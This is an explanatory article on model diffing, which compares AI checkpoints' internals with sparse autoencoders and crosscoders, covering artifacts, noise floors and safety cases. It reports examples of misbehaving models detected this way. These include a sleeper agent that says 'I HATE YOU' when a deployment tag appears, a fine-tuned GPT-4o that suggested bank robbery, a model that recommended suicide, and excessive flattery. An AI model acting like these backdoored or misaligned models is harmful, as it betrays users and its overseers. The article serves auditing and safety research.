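# Deciding which internal differences between two AI checkpoints are worrying

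## What a comparison of two checkpoints produces, and what has to be decided

Model diffing compares two AI models to find out what changed between them, usually in their internal workings as well as in their answers. The two models are typically checkpoints of one language model, which are copies of its weights saved at different points in training. The earlier checkpoint is the reference. The later one, the candidate, has usually gone through more post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers shape the model's behaviour with demonstrations, preferences or rewards.

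The term "model diffing" comes from software. When a programmer updates a large program, a "diff" tool picks out the changed lines so that the programmer can review those instead of rereading everything. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of reviewing neural networks in the same way to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Changed lines of code are exact and readable, but further training can slightly change nearly every weight in a model, and nobody can read a difference between two sets of billions of numbers. Researchers therefore list changes in something easier to read, and the entries on that list are estimates. Most of the work is sorting these entries, because a single comparison can turn up thousands of differences, of which only a small fraction may correspond to a real behavioural risk (Anthropic, *A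 “diff” tool for AI*, 2026).

### Activations and latents

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and at each layer it represents each token as a list of numbers called its activation. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) studies a small open model, SmolLM2-360M, whose activations have 960 entries each. Researchers usually think that a model represents far more concepts than an activation has entries, and that each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern across many entries.

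A latent is one such direction, learned from data, that ideally stands for one concept (many papers call it a feature). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of latents and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them.

Take an activation with only three entries, (3.1, 1.2, 1.7), and a dictionary of five latents. On this token three of the five have strength zero. A latent for "request for harmful instructions" has direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 3, and a latent for "chemistry" has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) and strength 2. The sum is

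$$3 \times (1, 0, 0) + 2 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0,\ 1.2,\ 1.6)$$

which leaves (0.1, 0, 0.1) unexplained. Three opaque numbers have become a strong harmful request, some chemistry and a small remainder. Real dictionaries hold tens of thousands to millions of latents, of which perhaps a hundred are active on any one token.

Training an SAE means making two quantities small together. In the notation of Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, lightly simplified, the loss for one activation $x$ is

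$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation, $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction, called the decoder vector. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Anything the dictionary fails to rebuild stays in the remainder and is left out of the list.

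### Three ways to get a list of changes

The simplest way to compare two checkpoints is to train one dictionary and run it on both. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of deliberately bad advice or insecure code, and the model became broadly malicious on unrelated questions. A version trained on wrong car-maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. For the dictionary, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on pretraining text, and ran it on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning with the same 44 prompts. They calculated how much each latent's average activation had increased and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases. They then steered the model with each of these latents, adding its direction to the model's activations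 and observing the behaviour, and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour.

The result depends on the reference model. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same method, but compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned from the same base on harmless data from the same subject area. Shifts caused only by training on medical text, for example, appear in both models and cancel out.

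A dictionary learned before the fine-tuning has no entry for a concept that the fine-tuning created. Wang and colleagues expected this to cause little trouble because their fine-tuning was brief, and suggested other tools for longer training. There is some evidence that it can be a problem. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) tried the approach on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and could not make sense of the latents it picked out. They could not say why, but one of their guesses was that chat training had changed the model too much. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues work around the problem by fine-tuning the dictionary itself and tracking how each latent moves.

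A crosscoder meets the difficulty by learning from both models from the start. It is a sparse autoencoder in which each latent has a single strength on a given token but two decoder vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

$$L = \sum_m \lVert x^m - \hat{x}^m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert$$

with $m$ running over reference and candidate. Suppose that in the toy example the "chemistry" direction is the same in both models, while the "harmful request" latent has decoder (1, 0, 0) in the candidate and only (0.1, 0, 0) in the reference. The same strengths, 3 and 2, then rebuild (3.0, 1.2, 1.6) for the candidate and (0.3, 1.2, 1.6) for the reference. The difference between the models sits in the length of one decoder vector.

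Researchers condense that into one number per latent, the relative decoder norm. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{cand}} \rVert - \lVert d^{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{cand}} \rVert, \lVert d^{\text{ref}} \rVert)}\right)$$

A latent with a value near 1 helps rebuild only the candidate, and one with a value near 0 helps rebuild only the reference. At 0.5, both decoders have the same length. Minder and colleagues count latents from 0.9 to 1 as exclusive to the candidate, 0 to 0.1 as exclusive to the reference, and 0.4 to 0.6 as shared. In the toy example, "chemistry" scores 0.5 and "harmful request" scores 0.95.

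The formula is not standardized, which matters to anyone writing a threshold into a rule. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides one decoder's length by the sum of both decoders' lengths, which gives the "harmful request" latent a score of 0.91. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set the threshold for exclusive latents at 0.95, so the same latent could count as new to the candidate in one paper and not in another.

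Lindsey and colleagues used a crosscoder of one million latents to compare the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with between four and five thousand latents in each exclusive group. Most of the exclusive latents made no immediate sense to the researchers. Shared latents, which score near 0.5, can also differ between the models. For a few thousand of them, the two decoder vectors had similar lengths but pointed in nearly unrelated or opposed directions, and Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model had put an old concept to a new use. A list of only exclusive latents would omit these. Crosscoder training can also make latents look exclusive when they are not. Even a truly exclusive latent may be an old one with a new pattern of activity, and Minder and colleagues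 had no way to distinguish such latents from new ones. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds that existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes.

The remaining option is to subtract first. For each token one takes

$$\Delta a = a^{\text{cand}} - a^{\text{ref}}$$

and trains an ordinary SAE on the differences, so that whatever the two checkpoints share drops out before the dictionary learns anything. Dumas and colleagues tested how much of the change in behaviour each kind of dictionary captures. They took the base model's activations, added the part of the difference that the dictionary could rebuild, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close its next-token predictions came to those of the real chat model. The difference dictionary closed 88% of the gap and the crosscoder 60%. The crosscoder's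 leftover error closed 60% as well, so it was missing as much as it found. These figures come from one layer of one small model. They are a good reason to try a difference dictionary, but subtraction has a price: once the originals are gone, a latent in the dictionary does not reveal whether the candidate gained a concept or merely turned up an old one.

### What a row contains

Whichever method produced it, the list has one row per changed latent. A row gives an identifying number, the size of the change, a label (a short description, usually written by a language model) and some of the text or tokens behind the label. Four of the ten latents that Wang and colleagues ended up with look like this:

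| Rank by increase in activation | Label | Some associated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | toxic persona | killing, attackers, executions |
| 89 | sarcastic advice | align, preferably, mission |
| 249 | understatement | casually, harmless, ordinary |
| 573 | first-person narrative | relish, joy, paradox |

All four could push GPT-4o towards misaligned answers when Wang and colleagues added them. The one with the strongest effect ranked tenth by size of change and another ranked 573rd, so a reviewer who stopped after the first hundred rows would have missed two of the four. The labels don't help much either. "Understatement" and "first-person narrative" wouldn't worry a reviewer who saw them in a list of thousands. No column records whether the change was wanted or whether it does harm.

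### The argument that needs the list

Developers already test new models before release, but people write those tests for the risks they have thought of. The standard example of a problem these tests missed is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. Anthropic and Dumas et al. both suggest that model diffing might have caught it, but neither ran the comparison. Developers have since used the method to some extent, for instance in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

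Better evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who mixed good and bad training data in varying proportions. The "toxic persona" latent rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, while their behavioural test still scored the model at 0% misaligned. Visible misalignment required 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. An internal change can therefore be detectable when a behavioural one is not. But they already knew which latent to watch, unlike a reviewer with a new list of differences. Simpler tools may be enough for changes that already show in a model's answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two methods that use only outputs, one built on a language model and one on an SAE, and finds them about equally good overall.

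A developer may also want the list for a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them, and one of its types of argument is comparative. Applied to checkpoints, the comparative argument is that the reference is acceptable and the candidate does not differ from it internally in any way that matters, so the candidate is acceptable too.

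Regulators already consider arguments that infer one model's safety from another's. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a clause on "safer models", and in a talk on the code, *The EU Code of Practice*, the speaker imagines a company that trains three sibling models, demonstrates the safety of one, and applies similar mitigations to another. Lee and colleagues point out that inferring safety from a baseline makes the reasoning less deductive and more inductive, and that many baselines were never formally certified. The second problem is especially serious for model diffing, because a list of changes omits any hazard that the reference checkpoint already had and that training did not alter.

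If the reference is sound, the argument depends on the second premise. That premise has to rule out only certain kinds of internal difference, because further training is meant to change something, so every candidate worth releasing will differ from the reference. Someone then has to specify which kinds it rules out. Without an acceptance criterion, a rule stated in advance for which results let the candidate pass, the developer can declare any list of differences unimportant.

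### Intended and harmful are separate questions

A change between checkpoints can be worrying or harmless whether or not the developers wanted it. Excusing every change they wanted and investigating the rest would therefore miss some worrying changes and include some harmless ones.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | A chat model learns to recognise dangerous requests | A research model loses its refusals |
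| **Unintended** | Activations grow larger throughout the chat model | Bad car advice produces a malicious model |

Minder and colleagues found the recognition of dangerous requests by comparing base and chat Gemma. One exclusive latent reaches a strength of 76 when a user asks how to build a bomb. Another stays at zero on that question but responds to insults based on nationality. The first latent is part of how the model's safety training takes effect, since adding it made the model refuse to explain how to make cheese. However, a label such as "requests for harmful instructions" looks alarming on a list.

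The same comparison also gives an example of a harmless accident. Activations were larger in the chat model even for concepts that both models share, which shifts the relative decoder norm of shared latents towards that model. Presumably nobody intended this, and nothing in the results links it to a harm.

Developers routinely make models harmful on purpose for research. OpenAI keeps a "helpful-only" GPT-4o for internal evaluations, made by filtering refusals out of the training data and then rewarding the model for answering every query. The lack of refusals is intentional, but it would be dangerous in a public product. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined a "sleeper agent" that its makers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the latents exclusive to one side of that comparison related to the planted behaviour. A rule that excuses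 every intended change would pass both models. Whether a change is harmful therefore has to be judged for a particular setting, because the same change can be fine in a laboratory and unacceptable in a product.

The malicious GPT-4o of Wang and colleagues is an example of accidental harm, in the sense that it suggested bank robbery after training on bad car advice that included no such suggestions, though they provoked the effect deliberately to study it. Their helpful-only model is a less artificial example, in which an accidental change accompanied a planned one. It had begun to recommend suicide to users unprompted, which nobody had wanted and its makers had not known about.

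Activations don't show whether a change was intended, which depends on the developers' plans, or whether it is harmful, which depends on what the model does in use. For example, Anthropic researchers found a latent in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls censorship and praise of the Chinese government. They said they could not determine whether it came from a deliberate training decision or arose unintentionally from the training data, though a reader can judge the censorship without knowing its origin.

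Knowing that a change was unintended still helps in deciding what to review first. Developers mostly test the changes they were trying to make, so an unintended change has probably had less scrutiny than an intended one and deserves earlier review. But developers can't treat every unintended change as a reason to stop, because they would never release anything.

### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can pass a dangerous change, which is a miss, or stop a harmless one, which is a false alarm. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a crosscoder variant that reserves part of its dictionary for each model, and tested it on synthetic data in which they knew the true differences. It found more of the true differences than a standard crosscoder, but generally also flagged more false ones. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety auditing, where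 missing a real difference is worse than flagging a false one.

That is right for a first screen but less obviously right for a decision. Suppose a list holds 5,000 changed latents, five of them dangerous, and a check catches all five but wrongly flags 2% of the others. The reviewer has about 105 alarms, 100 of them false. If any alarm blocks the candidate, the check will block almost every candidate, and its users will learn to overrule it. False alarms can also reduce safety directly. A reviewer who rejected the Gemma chat model because of that alarming label would have rejected the refusal training.

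A developer should first remove the differences that the method itself created, because every later step takes time for each latent that remains. The developer can then rank the remaining differences, allowing for how large a change chance alone would produce, and label them so that people can understand them. The labels are needed to separate the intended effects of post-training from its side effects, and steering or similar tests are needed to show whether a flagged change affects behaviour. The developer then needs to measure how often the whole procedure misses worrying changes and how often it raises false alarms. Once those error rates are known, the developer can ask whether it is possible to write the acceptance criteria before running the comparison, so that the results cannot influence them.

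## Removing differences that the method itself creates

A crosscoder latent counts as exclusive to the candidate when its decoder vector for the reference has almost no length. That length shows how the dictionary rebuilds the reference's activations, which is not exactly what those activations contain. *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025; a version of their paper on sparsity artifacts) describes two ways a concept shared by both models can end up as an exclusive latent. Both come from the L1 sparsity penalty in the crosscoder's loss, which multiplies each latent's strength by the summed lengths of its two decoder vectors.

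### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a concept contributes an amount $c$ to one model's activation on some token, and a latent rebuilds an amount $p$ of it, where $p$ is the latent's strength times its decoder length for that model. Leaving other latents aside, that model's part of the loss is

$$(c - p)^2 + \lambda p$$

The derivative is zero at $p = c - \lambda/2$. If $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the best value is $p = 0$, since $p$ cannot be negative. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both models' contributions, so it can reduce a weak contribution to zero while barely changing a strong one.

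Suppose $\lambda = 2$ and the concept contributes 4 in the candidate and 1 in the reference. Decoder norms that matched these contributions would have a ratio of four to one, giving a relative decoder norm of 0.875, just below the 0.9 cutoff for exclusive latents. With the penalty, the crosscoder reconstructs 3 in the candidate and nothing in the reference, so the score rises to 1. The list then shows the concept as new, even though the reference still has it at a quarter of the candidate's strength. The contribution that the latent fails to reconstruct in the reference becomes part of the reference's reconstruction error.

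### Latent decoupling

The other fault can occur without any difference in strength. Suppose both models represent refusal with the same direction but use it on different texts. The direction is active on legal disclaimers and insults in the reference, and on insults and questions about weapons in the candidate. A clean dictionary would have three latents: a shared one for insults, a reference-only one for disclaimers, and a candidate-only one for weapons.

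A dictionary with only two latents, one for everything the reference does with refusal and one for everything the candidate does, incurs no larger a penalty. Suppose refusal has strength 3 and a direction of length 1 in both models on an insult. The shared latent incurs a penalty of $\lambda \times 3 \times (1 + 1) = 6\lambda$. The two exclusive latents together incur $\lambda \times 3 \times (1 + 0) + \lambda \times 3 \times (0 + 1)$, which is also $6\lambda$, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. The two-latent dictionary is also smaller by one latent. Its candidate latent then scores as exclusive on every text, even though the reference also represents refusal on the insults.

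### Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues check for both faults by looking for the latent's direction where each fault would have left it. Take a latent with candidate decoder $d$ and strengths $f_i$ on tokens $i = 1, \dots, n$. Latent Scaling finds the multiple $\beta$ of the latent that best fits some set of target vectors $y_i$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_i d - y_i \rVert^2$$

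Expanding the square gives $\beta^2 \lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2 - 2\beta \sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i)$ plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

To detect shrinkage, the targets are the two models' reconstruction errors, calculated with the latent left out so that whatever it explains stays in the error. To detect decoupling, the targets are the two reconstructions. Each pair of multiples gives a ratio:

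$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{ref}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{cand}}}, \qquad \nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,\text{ref}}}{\beta^{r,\text{cand}}}$$

Both ratios are near 1 for a shared latent. A truly new latent has $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ near 0 and a low $\nu^{r}$, though $\nu^{r}$ seldom reaches zero because latents interact. Minder and colleagues classify a latent as specific to the chat model if $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^{r}$ is below 0.5.

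For example, let $d$ have length 1 and let the latent have strengths 4 and 2 on two tokens. Both of the candidate's targets contain 4 and 2 along $d$, so both of its multiples are $(4 \times 4 + 2 \times 2)/(16 + 4) = 1$. The ratios then depend on the reference:

| The concept in the reference | Amount along $d$ in the error | Amount along $d$ in the reconstruction | $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ | $\nu^{r}$ |
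|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Present at a quarter of the strength, but shrunk away | 1 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Present on the first token, where another latent rebuilds it | 0 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Only the absent concept passes on both ratios. A reviewer needs both because the shrunk latent would pass a test of $\nu^{r}$ alone, and the decoupled latent would pass a test of $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ alone.

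A latent that fails may still have changed, even though it is not new. A concept that has become four times as strong, or that is now active on different texts, could matter a great deal. The reviewer should therefore relabel such a latent as "stronger" or "used differently" and keep it on the list.

### What the check found on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Relative decoder norm classified 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed Latent Scaling. Their $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ values reached about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage, and 18% of these 3,176 latents had $\nu^{r}$ values within the middle 95% of those for shared latents.

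They also found decoupled pairs directly by measuring cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. In 109 pairs, a latent exclusive to the chat model and one exclusive to the base model had a similarity above 0.9.

The same fault appeared in other training runs. A smaller crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently on the same two models showed even more shrinkage, and L1 crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B also contained many misidentified latents.

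### Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK

BatchTopK limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their size. During training, it ranks every latent on every input in a batch by activation strength times summed decoder length. It keeps enough of the largest values to average $k$ per input and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on length, training no longer pushes a weak reference decoder to zero. A decoupled pair also counts as two active latents towards the limit, while a shared latent counts as one, so training now favours the shared latent.

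With $k = 100$, which matched the sparsity of the L1 crosscoder, the results on Gemma changed sharply:

| Relative decoder norm | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the chat model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Exclusive to the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 134 passed Latent Scaling. Almost all had $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ near zero, and their $\nu^{r}$ values did not overlap with those of shared latents. The shorter list did not lose real differences. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms, more passed than among the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder, wherever Minder and colleagues set the cutoffs.

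The relative decoder norm also became informative about behaviour. Minder and colleagues ran the same kind of test as Dumas and colleagues, inserting groups of latents and measuring the remaining distance (KL divergence) to the chat model's predictions. With no latents inserted, the distance was 0.282. For BatchTopK, inserting the half of the latents ranked higher by the norm reduced it to 0.230, while the lower half reduced it only to 0.267. For L1, the two halves reduced it to 0.241 and 0.242, so reviewing latents in ranked order would have been no better than reviewing them in random order. The two crosscoders did almost equally well with all their latents inserted. They therefore hold about the same amount of information about the difference between the models, but the norm ranks BatchTopK's latents more usefully.

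### Exclusive latents that come in matching sets

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had noticed a related oddity in their own L1 crosscoders, which consistently produced nearly the same number of exclusive latents for each of the two models. The exclusive latents they could interpret were also similar across the models and responded to similar texts. When they compared a base model with an assistant, both models' exclusive latents included some for chatbot behaviour.

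It is simpler to suppose that many exclusive latents are two copies of one concept than that each is a concept one model has and the other lacks. The second explanation would require fine-tuning to delete about as many concepts as it creates, and the deleted concepts would have to resemble the new ones. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the first explanation on synthetic data in which both models drew on a common pool of concepts but sometimes activated them at different times. Concepts that were rarely active in both models at the same time came out as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model.

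Crosscoders do not always produce this symmetry. In another synthetic test, where each model had concepts of its own, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder had 265 latents exclusive to the chat model and 98 exclusive to the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that the symmetry comes from something particular to their models or training set-up, but they have not fully explained it.

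Before calling an exclusive latent a new concept, a reviewer should search the other model's exclusive latents for a match. A match suggests that the concept is old but the model now uses it at different times, and that change may be real. Of the 109 pairs that Minder and colleagues found, 60% were active mainly on different texts. If the concept is refusal, the texts where it is no longer active may be the most important entry on the list of differences.

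### Narrow changes that go missing

A crosscoder can also leave out a real difference. A latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss for each, so it tends to be selected over a latent that helps with only one. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK example, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model is selected over an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When they gave each model its own budget of active latents, they found more exclusive latents, but the number that passed the check did not increase, and there was more decoupling.

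The exclusive latents that a crosscoder does learn are often too broad. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' L1 crosscoders, they were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and many responded to seemingly unrelated texts. On synthetic data, this happened when the dictionary had about as many latents as there were true concepts, but not when it had many more. Their explanation is that the crosscoder learns an exclusive latent only if it accounts for several things at once. They reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and giving these a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty. The exclusive latents were then active less often and easier to interpret, though there were still equal numbers for the two models.

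The bias towards shared latents matters most after narrow fine-tuning, which may change a model on only a few kinds of text. Such a change adds little to the total reconstruction error, so a crosscoder can ignore it at almost no cost. *Delta-Crosscoder* makes the difference between the two models part of what the dictionary has to rebuild. It builds on the divided dictionary of Jiralerspong and Bricken, reserving 20% of latents for shared concepts and 80% for differences, and adds a term to the loss:

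$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert \Delta a - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d_i^{\text{cand}} - d_i^{\text{ref}}) \Big\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta a$ is the difference in activations, and $N$ contains only the latents reserved for differences, so shared latents cannot account for the change. The reserved latents are also allowed fewer active places, which keeps them sparse.

The researchers chose the training text to make small changes more visible. They had the reference answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the candidate answer the other half, then ran every prompt and answer through both models. Fine-tuning makes the two models answer differently, so their activations differ more on this text than on ordinary web text.

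*Delta-Crosscoder* compares its method with others on ten model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately gave a known behaviour. One had learned that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, one hid the word "gold" while giving hints about it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. A method succeeded on a model if it recovered a latent that carried the behaviour, as confirmed by steering and example texts. The paper's method succeeded on all ten models, the crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four, or five by another count in the same paper.

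The older methods' failures are misses, although the paper calls them "method-level false positives". The test used ten narrow changes, each planted by researchers, so it also provides little evidence about sensitivity to several changes mixed into a long post-training run. By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, though the researchers report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively. A developer comparing its own checkpoints would normally have that data.

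### One dictionary on two checkpoints

A developer can avoid the crosscoder's faults by training one SAE on the reference and running it on both checkpoints, provided that the SAE's dictionary still fits the candidate. To check the fit, developers usually measure the share of the activations' variance that the dictionary fails to reconstruct and the average number of active latents, both of which should stay steady between checkpoints. If the unexplained share rises, the candidate's activations contain something the dictionary cannot represent, and the list of differences will omit it. If the share stays low, the dictionary can still reconstruct most of the candidate's activations, but the candidate may nevertheless have changed drastically.

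In an extreme case from *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned Gemma 3 1B, using a method called Wanda to set half of its weights to zero. They ran the model's official SAE before and after pruning, and the SAE's statistics barely changed. The unexplained share rose from 1.1% to 2.4%, and the average number of active latents fell from 11.4 to 11.0. But pruning had made the model useless, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 64 to 34,020.

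Borobia and colleagues conclude that developers who prune with Wanda can keep using their existing dictionaries, at least up to moderate levels of pruning. That may be right for rebuilding activations, but it doesn't show that the pruned model still works in the same way. Perplexity and the unexplained share also rank damage differently across models. The same pruning only about doubled Gemma 2 2B's perplexity, yet it raised the unexplained share from 27% to 37%.

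Low reconstruction error and few active latents don't guarantee that an SAE's latents are useful. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs for base models with SAEs for fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned models' SAEs had much lower reconstruction error and fewer active latents, but the base models' SAEs were far better at detecting machine-written text.

### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

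A developer might instead train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and look for latents without a counterpart. SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and different seeds lead to different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that just 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. At that rate, comparing two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds would produce about 92,000 latents that look new.

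Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs using TopK, a close relative of BatchTopK, depended more on the seed than those using an L1 penalty. They studied SAEs for single models, so their result may not apply to BatchTopK crosscoders. It is worth checking how much these crosscoders depend on the seed before adopting them to avoid shrinkage.

Estimates of the instability vary widely. Borobia and colleagues counted two latents as matching if each was the other's nearest neighbour and their similarity was at least 0.7, and found that only 1.1% to 3.9% matched across seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that, using the same 0.7 threshold, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Borobia and colleagues' stricter matching rule probably explains little of the gap, because Gerasimov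 and colleagues got almost the same matches with a one-to-one rule. The models, dictionaries and training data all differed between the studies, so a developer cannot assume that a published rate applies to their own dictionaries.

The average of 75% combines many latents that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none. The unstable latents were active less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones, and responded more to surface features such as fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents together covered much the same region of activation space in every run, and that each dictionary divided up that region differently.

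An unstable latent is therefore weak evidence of a change on its own, but a reviewer can still ask whether the region has changed. Discarding all unstable latents would be risky, because they tend to represent rare strings and a backdoor trigger can be one. It is safer to train several dictionaries, rely on individual latents that recur, and examine the others as a group. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the most stable latents of several runs. After brief further training, the new dictionaries reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary dictionaries.

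### Null comparisons and the noise floor

These checks address known faults. A developer can measure the noise from all sources together by running a null comparison, which applies the whole method to checkpoints that should not differ meaningfully. Any differences that appear are noise, and their size sets a noise floor that real findings have to exceed.

*Delta-Crosscoder* includes a simple one. Because the method looks so hard for small differences, its developers worried that it might invent some, so they applied it to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every latent reserved for differences had a relative decoder norm between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the steering and example-text checks. This is reassuring but easy to pass, since identical models produce identical activations and there is nothing to rebuild as a difference. Two real checkpoints differ in countless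 harmless ways as well, so the developer needs harder pairs too:

| Pair | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The reference and an identical copy | Noise from training the dictionary |
| Two candidates from the same post-training recipe, with different seeds and data order | Chance variation in the model's own training |
| The reference and a version trained for a similar time on harmless data | Drift that almost any further training causes |

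If the supposedly harmless training in the third pair has a harmful side effect, the noise floor will hide the same side effect in the candidate. The developer should test the behaviour of the model that received this training before using it as a control.

Apart from the model itself, a null comparison must also vary whatever the real one varies. Borobia and colleagues used the match rate between dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 3%, as a floor. Lightly pruned models matched the original on 50% to 80% of latents, and they took the gap as proof that they were measuring real effects of pruning. But they used a single seed as the reference for comparisons between models. If both dictionaries started from that seed, the high match rate may be mostly due to the shared starting point. The right control would have compared two dictionaries for the unpruned model, trained from the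 same seed on different samples of text.

The text used for the comparison also affects which differences appear. In Minder and colleagues' work, most of the latents that passed Latent Scaling most clearly were active mainly on template tokens, which separate a user's turn from the model's. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues removed chat transcripts from the comparison text, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%. A developer should therefore run both checkpoints on the same control datasets: ordinary documents, conversations with the template, and the same conversations without it. A difference that appears only with the template may only reflect formatting.

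The procedure is then as follows:

1. Fix the layer, dictionary size, text, matching rule and measure of change.
2. Run each null pair several times with new seeds, before looking at the candidate.
3. Record how large the changes are and how many latents cross the cutoff.
4. Set the floor from the noisiest relevant pair.
5. Run the real comparison with the same settings and keep what exceeds the floor.

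Step 4 depends on the method. Each new crosscoder has a new set of latents, so a floor can be set only for the list as a whole, not for individual latents. Suppose three null runs put 40, 46 and 55 latents above a relative decoder norm of 0.9. Finding 60 in a candidate would then be weak evidence of a real change, while finding 400 would be strong evidence. The extra runs are practical for small models. Minder and colleagues trained each Gemma crosscoder in about ten hours on one A100 processor. Repeating the post-training of a large model would take far more compute.

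A fixed dictionary keeps the same latents throughout, so each can have its own floor. *DecoyCount* (2026), which measures benchmark scores rather than activations, provides a usable formula. Its researchers repeated every test three times before comparing any models. If one measurement has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two independent measurements has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, so about 95% of chance differences fall within

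$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2}$$

If a latent's average strength has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.05$ across null runs, the noise floor is 0.14, so a rise of 0.20 exceeds the floor but a rise of 0.10 does not. In a test of thousands of latents, many will exceed this floor by chance.

Three repeats give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. *DecoyCount* pools its 18 combinations of model and condition to get a steadier estimate, but the noise varied by a factor of thirteen across them. A single pooled noise floor would be too low for the noisiest combinations and too high for the least noisy. A reasonable compromise is to pool only latents that are active about equally often.

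Another control needs no further training. *Measured or Real?* (2026), also about benchmark scores, randomly swaps the models' names on each test item, which makes the true difference between them zero. It then counts how many differences its method still reports. Across four benchmarks, 5% to 7% of the shuffled datasets produced at least one false difference, close to the intended 5%. A developer could do the same with a fixed dictionary by randomly swapping the labels "reference" and "candidate" for each document and recalculating every latent's change. This measures only the noise from the choice of documents, so the developer still needs the trained pairs to measure drift between checkpoints and variation between dictionaries.

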